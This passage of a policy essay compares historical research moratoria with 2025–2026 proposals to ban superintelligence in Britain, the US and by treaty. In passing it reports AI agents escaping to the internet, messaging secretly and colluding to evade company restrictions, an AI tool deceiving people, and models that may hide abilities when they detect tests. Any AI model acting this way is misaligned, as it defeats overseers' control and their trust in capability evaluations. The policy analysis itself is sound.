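- the field had few enough members for them to act together
- no government was racing to be first
- the pioneers were open to persuasion and gave up their own projects.

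The columnist suggests that the halt needed all five conditions and that AI meets none of them. One success cannot show that every condition was necessary, and other cases suggest that some were not. The 14-day rule has lasted since 1990, although an embryo in a dish threatens nobody outside the laboratory. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on safeguards largely because they thought they could contain the harm. Italy gave up its nuclear reactors after investing heavily in them.

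Whether the condition about commercial capital holds also depends on what a restriction covers. Companies have money invested in mirror-image chemistry. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* mentions a mirror-molecule drug in trials against brain cancer and leukaemia. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria would still allow such drugs, so the companies that make them have no reason to resist. People who write a restriction can sometimes create this condition by permitting the profitable work.

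Persuading the pioneers is enough only while nobody else can do the work. This was the case for recombinant DNA in 1974. By 2018, others could use CRISPR, and He Jiankui, who had no part in inventing it, ignored its pioneers' calls for restraint. A field's small size also helps only for a time, since fields grow. These conditions better explain how a halt begins than how it lasts, and a halt that begins with scientists will probably need laws later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar point about mirror life, where hundreds of scientists and other experts support safeguards but governments have not yet made commitments.

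The absence of a race between states seems to matter more. The Soviet Union, which committed the worst known breach in the cases below, was competing with a military rival.

Maas offers different conditions. He thinks restraint has been easier when a technology needed a long, uncertain programme of work with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled that work, and when the public disliked the idea. A project that earns nothing until it is finished can end if its funder loses interest. Karpf explains the absence of human clones similarly. A rogue scientist would have needed an expensive laboratory and a team willing to deceive their university's ethics board, and all of them would have risked their careers on a method that rarely worked even in sheep.

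### Six cases compared

The ratings below are rough, and the outcomes are those known so far. A "clear object" means people can tell what the rule forbids.

| Case | Clear object | Commercial value | Military value | Substitute | Detectable breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day rule | Yes, a number of days | Low so far | None | Partial: younger embryos and embryo models | Yes in Britain, less so in countries without national oversight | No known breach, but no laboratory could reach the limit until about 2016 |
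| US funding limits | Yes, the terms of a grant | Moderate, from hoped-for treatments | None | Private and state money, and later iPS cells | Yes, through accounts | The government mostly kept to them, and research continued with other money |
| Reproductive cloning | Yes, transfer to a womb | Low | None | IVF or donated eggs and sperm, for most people | Only if someone talks | No proven birth, perhaps because it is so difficult |
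| Inherited gene editing | Mostly, though Britain permits mitochondrial donation | Possibly high | Speculative | Embryo testing, for most couples | Poorly | One known breach, with three children born |
| Asilomar | Yes, two kinds of experiment | High, but later | Some | None at first, then weakened bacteria | Yes, among a few laboratories | Scientists kept to it for seven months, then adopted safety rules |
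| Biological weapons | No, it depends on purpose | None for the weapons | Disputed | Nuclear and conventional weapons, for some states | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty, and no state now openly claims a right to the weapons |

A decision to forgo a technology seems more likely to hold when it is clear what is being forgone. Biological weapons were the only case where this was unclear, and they had the worst breach, the Soviet programme. But they were also the only case in which a major power wanted the forbidden thing for its army, and either fact could explain the breach. Easy detection cannot be essential, because nobody is known to have cloned a child, even though a clinic might well be able to hide it. Substitutes appear in nearly every row, which fits the view of Barnett and his co-founders that people give up most easily what they can replace. These substitutes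 worked in different ways. Embryo testing reduced the demand for gene editing, while private money let scientists continue the research that Congress had declined to fund.

Six cases are too few to separate the influences of these five features, which can combine in 32 ways if each is either present or absent. The cases are also not independent. Asilomar became a model for later scientists, and the same kinds of people, often in the same few countries, argued over embryos, cloning and gene editing.

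The outcomes could also still change. Geoengineering looked like a settled taboo in 2005, and a table drawn up in 2015 would have shown no breaches of the restraint on inherited gene editing. *Unravelling the dynamics of technological decline* examines why some abandoned technologies return and others do not, using three cases that include cloud seeding in the United States.

People have sometimes stopped work that they were able to do and had good reasons to want, and in a few cases they stopped for the reasons they gave. These cases refute the strongest form of inevitability, in which choices make no difference. But the sample is too small and selective to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

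The table also has no example of a technology that every capable actor left alone for decades even though it had large, immediate commercial or military value and no substitute. Such a case would be the most informative. Barnett and his co-founders would say that none exists because none is possible. Maas would reply that people seldom look for abandoned technologies and easily misread the ones they find. To decide between them, someone would have to list the technologies that experts in, say, 1960 considered feasible and valuable, and find out what happened to each.

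## Proposals to forgo superintelligence and where they draw the line

The best-known proposal to forgo superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on its development until there is scientific consensus and public support for lifting the ban. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, how to measure consensus or support, or how early in a research programme "development" begins. Leaving these questions open made the statement easy to sign, but a legislature would have to answer them.

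In an open letter in March 2023, the Institute had called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company paused that year. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the letter and the 2025 statement in support of a draft bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres, but the two proposals differ. The 2023 pause would have temporarily interrupted work that companies were already doing, whereas the 2025 prohibition would apply, possibly for ever, to a system that nobody has built. A company could endorse the 2025 statement while training its next model.

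### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes nearly identical wording from the bill as introduced. Because the definition does not mention intelligence, it would cover a program that could only hack, if it could paralyse the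 police, and exclude a brilliant system that posed no threat to security.

The draft makes it a crime to try to develop such a system, to recklessly risk developing one, or to operate one. It also bans AI systems from doing AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that they shape its aims or methods without a person's approval before each important stage. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against making their systems better at hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, or developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who bought it, how much they bought and, if known, for what purpose.

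The ban has hardly any exemptions. A developer could not defend herself by arguing that she meant to cure a disease or had followed a voluntary safety code. The ban also binds the government, so the intelligence services could not legally build a superintelligence. An individual could avoid conviction only by showing that she did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

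Inspectors could enter laboratories, test AI systems and examine records, and ministers could order a company to stop. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment, compared with ten years for growing an embryo past 14 days. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the forbidden models destroyed. Unlike the 2025 statement, the draft names no conditions for lifting the ban, so the ban would be permanent unless Parliament repealed it.

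The draft covers only work that takes place substantially in Britain, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could escape the ban by moving its research abroad. To deal with this, the draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to convene an international meeting of ministers every six months.

The bill is unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, and few of those pass without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and that the government declined. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are considering narrower measures on national security threats. The Commons scheduled a second reading, the first debate on the bill's principles, for 13 November, but Mondaq's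 *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to go little further. Sobel also wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### The Sanders and Casar bill in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That might have outlawed models already on sale. In the bill they introduced on 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also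 covered any system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover existing models. Pinsent Masons mentions a recent case in which an AI tool deceived people to reach its goal.

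The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and place a moratorium on other advanced AI. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the moratorium would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a working review process. A licensing system would then require companies to hold a federal charter, submit their plans before development, and get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill would not restrict smaller systems, and Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

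Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and be forced to surrender their technology for destruction. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was still in committee in both houses in November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control. President Trump could still veto it.

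### Drafts for other countries and for a treaty

ControlAI has also given a draft bill to US congressional offices of both parties. Its founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would forbid superintelligence while letting companies develop other AI for defence and commerce. Internationally, he proposes bilateral agreements rather than a global regulator. Deterrence and Western control over the supply of advanced chips would enforce these agreements.

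The treaty described in ControlAI's British draft would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, limit its precursors, provide for inspections, and include measures to induce other states to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Under its plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. This prohibition is conditional, like the one in the 2025 statement, but the plan also includes a way to check compliance.

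### The United Nations in September, and "pacing"

World leaders discussed AI at the UN in the same week the American bill appeared. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Neither the countries nor Guterres asked for a ban on superintelligence.

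President Trump refused any international control of AI. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But in the same speech he ordered the government to call all AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake. He was probably defending AI in general, so his words are poor evidence of his views on systems that outperform all humans. Vice President J.D. Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop," as Miotti reports.

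On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council they were willing to slow down. Amodei said badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). They asked governments to cooperate on common standards for testing models and on disclosing incidents.

Slowing development in this way would lower the risk of extinction if researchers used the extra time to solve safety problems, so Miotti goes too far in arguing that it would do nothing about that risk. But a slowdown does not commit anyone to stop if the problems remain unsolved.

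*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause work if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Each company would decide for itself when that had happened, and would have a large financial stake in the decision.

The Future of Life Institute asked for less at the UN than in its statement. Its president, Aguirre, asked every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm and exclude those that could not meet basic safety requirements. He wanted to halt outright only the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems.

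### Whether superintelligence is too vague to ban

In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the government should take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Landes warns that the American bill needs a definition that can survive constitutional scrutiny. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

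Even the campaigners define superintelligence differently. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal for shutting down AI in an emergency, defines it as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The definitions differ on whether two hypothetical systems would count as superintelligence. One can only hack, but well enough to disable a country's police and army. The other equals skilled people at most office work and is no more dangerous than they are.

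| Definition | The hacking system | The office worker |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Not covered | Not covered |
| American bill, early September summary | Perhaps covered | Covered |
| American bill as introduced | Perhaps covered | Not covered |
| ControlAI's British draft | Covered | Not covered |
| ControlAI's amendment | Covered only if it could also escape oversight and upset international stability | Not covered |

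Supporters of a ban can reply that courts regularly apply vague laws. No definition of fraud settles every case, yet judges still convict people of obvious fraud. A vague ban could similarly help prosecute someone who had built an obvious superintelligence, but by then it might be too late. A company trying to obey the law needs to know beforehand how close to superintelligence it can legally come.

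Both bills deal with this by restricting precursors that officials can look for before a superintelligence exists, such as hacking skill or automated AI research. That is a better answer, but people would then forgo much more than superintelligence.

### Whether the danger is overstated

According to Mondaq, Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) notes that such figures are individual estimates with no scientific consensus behind them. It also quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who responded to an essay by Amodei by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and President Xi Jinping, who said AI will "always remain under human control".

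Campaigners cite a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sanders's office. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its systems, which weakens the case for Xi's confidence. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would kill everyone, because humans regained control.

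Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and AI company employees have endorsed a bill that could shut down their employers' main projects. Sceptics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, but that does not explain either action.

Waiting could be justified even if Hubinger's estimate is wrong. By the earlier break-even calculation, someone who puts the risk at 1% could still favour a year's delay if it removed enough of the danger, but justifying a permanent ban would take a stronger argument.

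### Cures and defences that a ban would cost

Altman told the Security Council that AI could bring something like "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery". A ban might mean losing much of that, along with the lives that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could save.

Supporters of a ban reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Casar expects medical breakthroughs from the AI his bill would permit, and Aguirre thinks controllable tools can cure diseases. This is plausible in many cases in medicine, since a system that designs drugs does not need to be able to run a company or command an army. Nobody knows whether it is true of the hardest problems, such as ageing. If some cures require superintelligence, people would forgo them for as long as the ban lasted.

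The reply is weaker for defensive uses. An AI system that finds security holes for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker, and a model that can design vaccines may also be able to help design a biological weapon. ControlAI's British draft is meant to restrict only the ability to do such things without meaningful human direction, but the same training often improves a system's ability to do them both with and without supervision.

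General improvements also pose a problem for the draft, because a model that becomes better at planning will probably become better at hacking too. Under the draft, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever a developer's work had materially improved one of the four restricted skills. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or taken it unreasonably. Even so, cautious lawyers might advise against building any model that was much better than the last one. Miotti wants other AI development to continue, so the draft would need to protect it more clearly.

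### Whether rivals would continue

Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and he intends the United States to stay ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If only one country stopped, it would lose its lead and the world would still face the danger.

Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, replies that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Sobel made a similar argument in the Commons, where he described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". If they are right, a state would gain nothing by developing superintelligence first.

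But the argument only restrains governments that believe it. A government that expects to control a superintelligence may see a chance of lasting military dominance, and neither Trump nor Xi talks as if control were impossible. Browne's case would become more persuasive in Washington and Beijing with evidence that developers keep losing control of their systems, and less persuasive with evidence that they had learned to control them.

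Governments could also agree on a ban without trusting each other if each could check what the others were doing, but inspectors would need something definite to look for. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked for basic inspections and safety standards in an agreement with China.

### Trying to write an AI limit as clear as 14 days

The table below shows how four possible AI limits do on the tests that the 14-day rule passed, except that connection to the danger replaces moral significance as a test. Each limit appears in some form in at least one of the two bills.

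| Possible limit | Can people count to it? | Can an inspector check it? | Connection to the danger | Useful work left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, from chips, electricity and records | Loose, and looser each year | Most small systems, but few of the best ones |
| Scores on capability tests | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | Good if the test is | Depends on the skill |
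| Automation of AI research | No | Partly, from records of who decided what | Close | Most AI outside AI companies |
| Stated intent to build superintelligence | No | Public statements easily, private aims poorly | Weak | Nearly everything |

**Training compute.** A law could read: "No one may train an AI system with more than 10²⁵ operations." An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a leading chip of 2023. The time it would take to reach the limit is

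10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 290,000 days.

A data centre with 10,000 of these chips would reach the limit in 29 days. An inspector who knew how many chips it had and how long they had been running could therefore work out whether a breach was possible, much as a British inspector can from the date on an embryo's record.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is arbitrary, because nothing in particular happens to a model at that point. An American bill from 2025 used a threshold ten times higher, according to CongressDocket. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the Sanders and Casar moratorium would start below the point where the 2023 letter asked companies to stop.

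The limit would also go out of date quickly. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in seven years. The 14-day limit on embryo research would have the same problem if embryos reached the primitive streak a little earlier every year. Officials could keep lowering the compute limit, but developers could not plan around it, and it would eventually apply to ordinary businesses.

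Developers could evade a limit on training computation sooner than that. They could train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or divide the training between several companies that each stayed under the limit. They could also let a finished model spend much longer on each problem, or run thousands of copies together. A careful law could count the computation used across all stages of training, but no one knows at that point how much a model will use after release.

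**Scores on capability tests.** Another law could ban anyone from keeping an AI system that can break into eight of ten specified computer networks without help. This limit measures a dangerous ability, and it is clear whether a system has reached it. But a developer learns the score only after building the system. A scientist can stop an embryo experiment on day 13, before the 14-day limit, but a model might go from breaking into four networks to nine between tests. Frequent tests during training would reduce this problem without removing it.

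A company could also train its model to fail the test, or the model might recognise the test and hide its abilities. ControlAI's British draft lets inspectors run secret tests without the developer watching, so a company cannot prepare for the exact questions. Secrecy is less effective against a model that underperforms whenever it detects signs of a test. A model that really does fail may pass a month later, when someone gives it better tools. The test would need constant replacement as network security changed, and security firms could not use a system that passes it to find holes in their own networks.

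**Automation of AI research.** Casar's ban on "AI building AI" and the British ban on autonomous AI research address what might be the most sudden route to superintelligence. If AI systems make better AI systems, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. Of the four candidates for where to draw the line, this one corresponds most closely to the danger.

Automated research is also hard to measure. AI companies already use agents for much of their research, and there is no clear point at which the agents go from helping to leading. The British draft uses human approval as the test, which a company could satisfy without real oversight. If agents proposed 500 experiments a day, an engineer who spent one minute on each would need more than eight hours to approve them all, and would understand few of them. The draft says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count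 when officials judge the four dangerous skills, but it has no such rule for automated research. Adding one would close the loophole, but inspectors would have to decide how much attention is enough.

The definition also covers designing AI chips and testing AI systems. A developer could therefore break the law by letting agents design and run safety tests, work that most supporters of a ban would want to encourage.

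Sobel wanted to make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which draws the line at what developers intend to build. This limit would spare anyone who was honestly building medical software. It would also have some practical effect, because companies have to tell investors and recruits what they are trying to build, and employees can report what managers say in private.

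A company could get around a ban on trying to build superintelligence by changing how it describes its work. Meta, for example, could rename its superintelligence laboratory and continue the same research. If American officials follow Trump's instruction to call all AI "super intelligence", the term will become useless as evidence of anyone's aims. A company could also build a superintelligence while only trying to build a better assistant, which is presumably why ControlAI's draft punishes recklessness as well as intent.

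Of the four, only compute gives a limit that a developer can anticipate and an outsider can verify with arithmetic. It is a poor guide to danger, so it works best for deciding whom to inspect. Legislators could require any company that exceeds 10²⁵ operations to submit to secret tests and keep records of who approved each experiment, and could forbid it to continue if the tests found specified abilities. This combination would be harder to evade than any of the limits alone, but it would depend on examiners who could choose good tests, replace them often and withstand pressure from the companies.

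## Does the embryo precedent transfer to AI?

People who want limits on AI often cite the Warnock committee, whose 14-day rule has lasted since 1990. Their argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies have limited research that promised great benefits.
2. Those limits worked.
3. Advanced AI resembles that research in the relevant ways.
4. Therefore, societies can and should limit advanced AI.

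The history of embryo research establishes the first premise. The second depends on what "worked" means. If people obeyed the earlier limits, that is enough to show that societies can limit AI. The claim that societies should limit AI requires that the earlier limits were right and that the reasons for them also apply to AI. A limit can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. The American government mostly kept to President Bush's funding rule, though many people thought it wrong, and the Soviet Union built biological weapons despite a ban that hardly anyone thinks was wrong.

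People in the AI debate also accept one claim without the other. On 29 January, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term, with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Stevenson, from Labour, thought nobody should suppress the AI revolution, whether or not they could.

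### What people infer from Warnock

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, makes the comparison at length in her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, which draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the early internet. According to Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), she finds the closest parallel to AI in the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s, when people had similar fears "about corporate influence, about an unknown future, about what it means to be human". The *Morning Star* notes her point that Warnock produced agreed rules during the culture wars of the 1980s.

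In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Verity Harding draws hope from her three cases that scientists and politicians can work with the public to guide a new technology. She does not conclude that anyone should forgo AI. Her publisher, Princeton University Press, says that she rejects the usual comparison with the atomic bomb and wants AI to "embrace limitations". Her main concern is who sets those limits. She told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone".

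Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, put a similar case to the British government in January 2026. She said that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, examines what the models do but not what they should do (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to answer the second question. Later that month she asked for a commission like Warnock's. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that the minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised the institute's work but promised nothing.

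Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, used the same history to argue for a moratorium. He told the Lords that Warnock proposed her limit when embryos could survive for only two days in a laboratory. Five or six days is more accurate, but the difference hardly affects his point. He added that settling the public's concerns early had given Britain a competitive advantage in embryology, and that leading on superintelligence could do the same. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he says that Britain regulated IVF before the technology had fully materialised. That is true of growing embryos for two weeks, but Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was already 12 when Parliament passed the Act.

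The precedent fits Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission better than Hunt's for a moratorium. Warnock's committee wanted embryo research to continue under licence, and the closest thing to a general halt was Enoch Powell's bill, which failed. Hunt could reply that Britain bans embryo research from day 14 onwards and that superintelligence is the equivalent of the older embryo, but he would then need to say what in AI development corresponds to day 14. Lord Tarassenko, who also spoke in the debate, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and supported the commission instead.

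Rahul Matthan, the Mint columnist who listed five conditions for the halt on mirror life, asks why AI researchers did not stop too. He sees the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter as an attempt to repeat Asilomar. By then the leading AI companies were worth tens of billions of dollars, and their founders had more influence over the work than pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who urged caution. Matthan concludes that AI policy cannot follow the mirror-life precedent, except perhaps in narrow areas such as AI that designs organisms by itself. Matthijs Maas, who collected cases of technological restraint, is a little more hopeful. He accepts in Verfassungsblog that history offers no reliable plan for restraining AI, but wants governments to keep restraint as a backup in case nobody can make advanced AI safe.

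### A moral objection and a danger

Laws restricting embryo research are based mainly on a moral objection, whereas most proposals to ban superintelligence are based on concern that it would be dangerous. The precedent therefore does little to show whether governments should ban superintelligence. Someone could think the 14-day rule for embryo research was exactly right and still consider the danger from AI negligible.

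The difference also affects what a compromise can achieve. Warnock's limit gave each side part of what it wanted by letting scientists study young embryos while protecting older ones. If superintelligence would escape human control, a rule that let companies build it with half the necessary precautions might protect nobody. Evidence could, however, do much more to end the AI dispute, since no experiment can show whether a blastocyst has a right to life, while research might show that people can reliably control a very capable system.

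Browne, the former defence secretary, gives an example of evidence settling such a question. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne complains that nobody has done the equivalent for superintelligence. His example supports a conditional prohibition, since a convincing calculation would remove his reason for the ban. The 14-day rule is a poor model for a conditional prohibition because it names no conditions for lifting it.

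Some opponents of superintelligence do have moral reasons. The Bishop of Hereford told the House of Lords that good decisions require wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and he wanted a moratorium until machines had these virtues and people could shut them down safely. A Warnock-style compromise might satisfy some people who share his unease, but it would do less to satisfy those who expect superintelligence to kill them.

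Governments may find it easier to maintain a limit on advanced AI than one on embryo research, because people have more reason to obey a rule that protects their own lives than one that protects embryos. This holds only if they believe AI is dangerous.

### When another country ignores the limit

Williams, in *Book Review*, doubts that one country's handling of IVF is much of a guide to governing a global industry, because British law would not protect the British from a superintelligence that a foreign company built and nobody could control. An embryo grown to day 20 in a foreign laboratory, by contrast, makes nobody in Britain less safe.

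Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that he worried even more about North Korea or al-Qaeda developing advanced AI first, and that a one-sided moratorium would constrain only the West. Al-Qaeda is unlikely to do so for now, because leading models require data centres with many thousands of chips. A rival state with such data centres is a much more serious worry, and cheaper training methods could eventually justify Markham's concern about smaller groups.

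The shared danger also gives governments a reason to cooperate that they never had with embryos. Hunt argues that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, and the nuclear treaty that the superpowers agreed in the 1980s. Both are closer precedents than Warnock, because they restrained rivals who could hurt each other. The nuclear treaty is presumably the 1987 one, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check that they had. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

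Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *The Selfish Moratorium*, go further and argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to stop. An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 10 points to a country, that losing it costs 10, and that a catastrophe costs every country 90. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country builds superintelligence and 25% if two countries race, with each equally likely to win. A country can then expect these results:

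| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The country stops** | 0 | 0.8 × (−10) − 0.2 × 90 = −26 |
| **The country builds** | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 | 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 × 90 = −22.5 |

The country does better to stop if its rival stops and to build if its rival builds. Both would prefer that neither build, so inspections might be enough to keep them to an agreement. But a government that put the chance of catastrophe from building alone below 10% would build even if its rival had stopped, because it would expect the gains from winning to outweigh that risk.

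President Trump talks like the leader of such a government. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him in September 2026 as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China by at least a year. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he and President Xi did agree on a channel for AI incidents, though it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. When they met again in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, while the United States kept its limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such talks could build the trust needed for a joint halt, but none of the two leaders' agreements slows AI development.

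### Private money

The British limit on embryo research cost companies very little, because nobody was selling anything that required a three-week embryo. AI companies already sell the systems that lead towards superintelligence. Chesterman reports that by 2022, of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers tracked, industry had released all but three. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-military academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. Withholding public money slowed American stem-cell research for a few years, but it would barely affect the leading AI companies.

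A small number of rich companies may still be easier to regulate than hundreds of laboratories. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. The institute sees this as evidence that a halt does not work, because Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for every customer, and Anthropic said people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue in rival systems. The institute recommends that governments control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop AI altogether.

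The episode also supports the opposite conclusion. A government made a leading company withdraw its best products from every customer. The order failed to remove the danger because it applied to only one company. A law that covered the others might have done better, though it would still have had no effect on foreign developers.

### A technology with many uses

Chesterman's main objection to the IVF comparison is that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which is to give a child to people who could not otherwise have one. That made it fairly easy to debate what went beyond it. AI has no single goal. Lloyd gave this as the government's reason for regulating most AI at the point of use. The medical regulator, for example, handles AI in medicine.

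Regulating how AI is used works for a tool that reads X-rays. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that it would fail for superintelligence, because a regulator could not control the use of something more intelligent than itself. If he is right, governments have to act during development, when nobody knows all the uses they would be giving up.

Matthan thinks a broad pause on AI would be especially harmful because AI speeds up biology and immunology, the sciences that revealed the danger of mirror life, so a pause could delay the discovery of other dangers. This is a good objection to stopping all advanced AI, but a weaker one to banning only superintelligence, which would still allow other AI, just as a ban on mirror bacteria still allows chemists to make mirror-image drugs. The AI ban would be harder to follow, though, because a developer may not know which improvement to a general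 model will make it superintelligent, while a chemist can tell a molecule from a bacterium.

### A limit set before anyone could reach it

Warnock's committee proposed its limit 32 years before any laboratory came close to it. The philosopher David Collingridge, whom Chesterman cites, explained why limits are rarely set so early. Governments could easily control a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are obvious, control has become difficult.

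Warnock largely avoided this dilemma because she based her limit on the primitive streak, which biologists already knew when to expect, rather than on a prediction of harm. Nobody can say what number of computing operations or what test score marks the start of superintelligence, so a government that set an AI limit 30 years early would probably choose the wrong one.

AI regulation is also unlikely to have 30 years. Williams worries about how long Britain took to regulate IVF. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, an equally slow process would produce a law about ten years too late. Parliament can move much faster. It banned reproductive cloning within three weeks of a court ruling, but nearly everyone supported that ban and no British company stood to lose from it.

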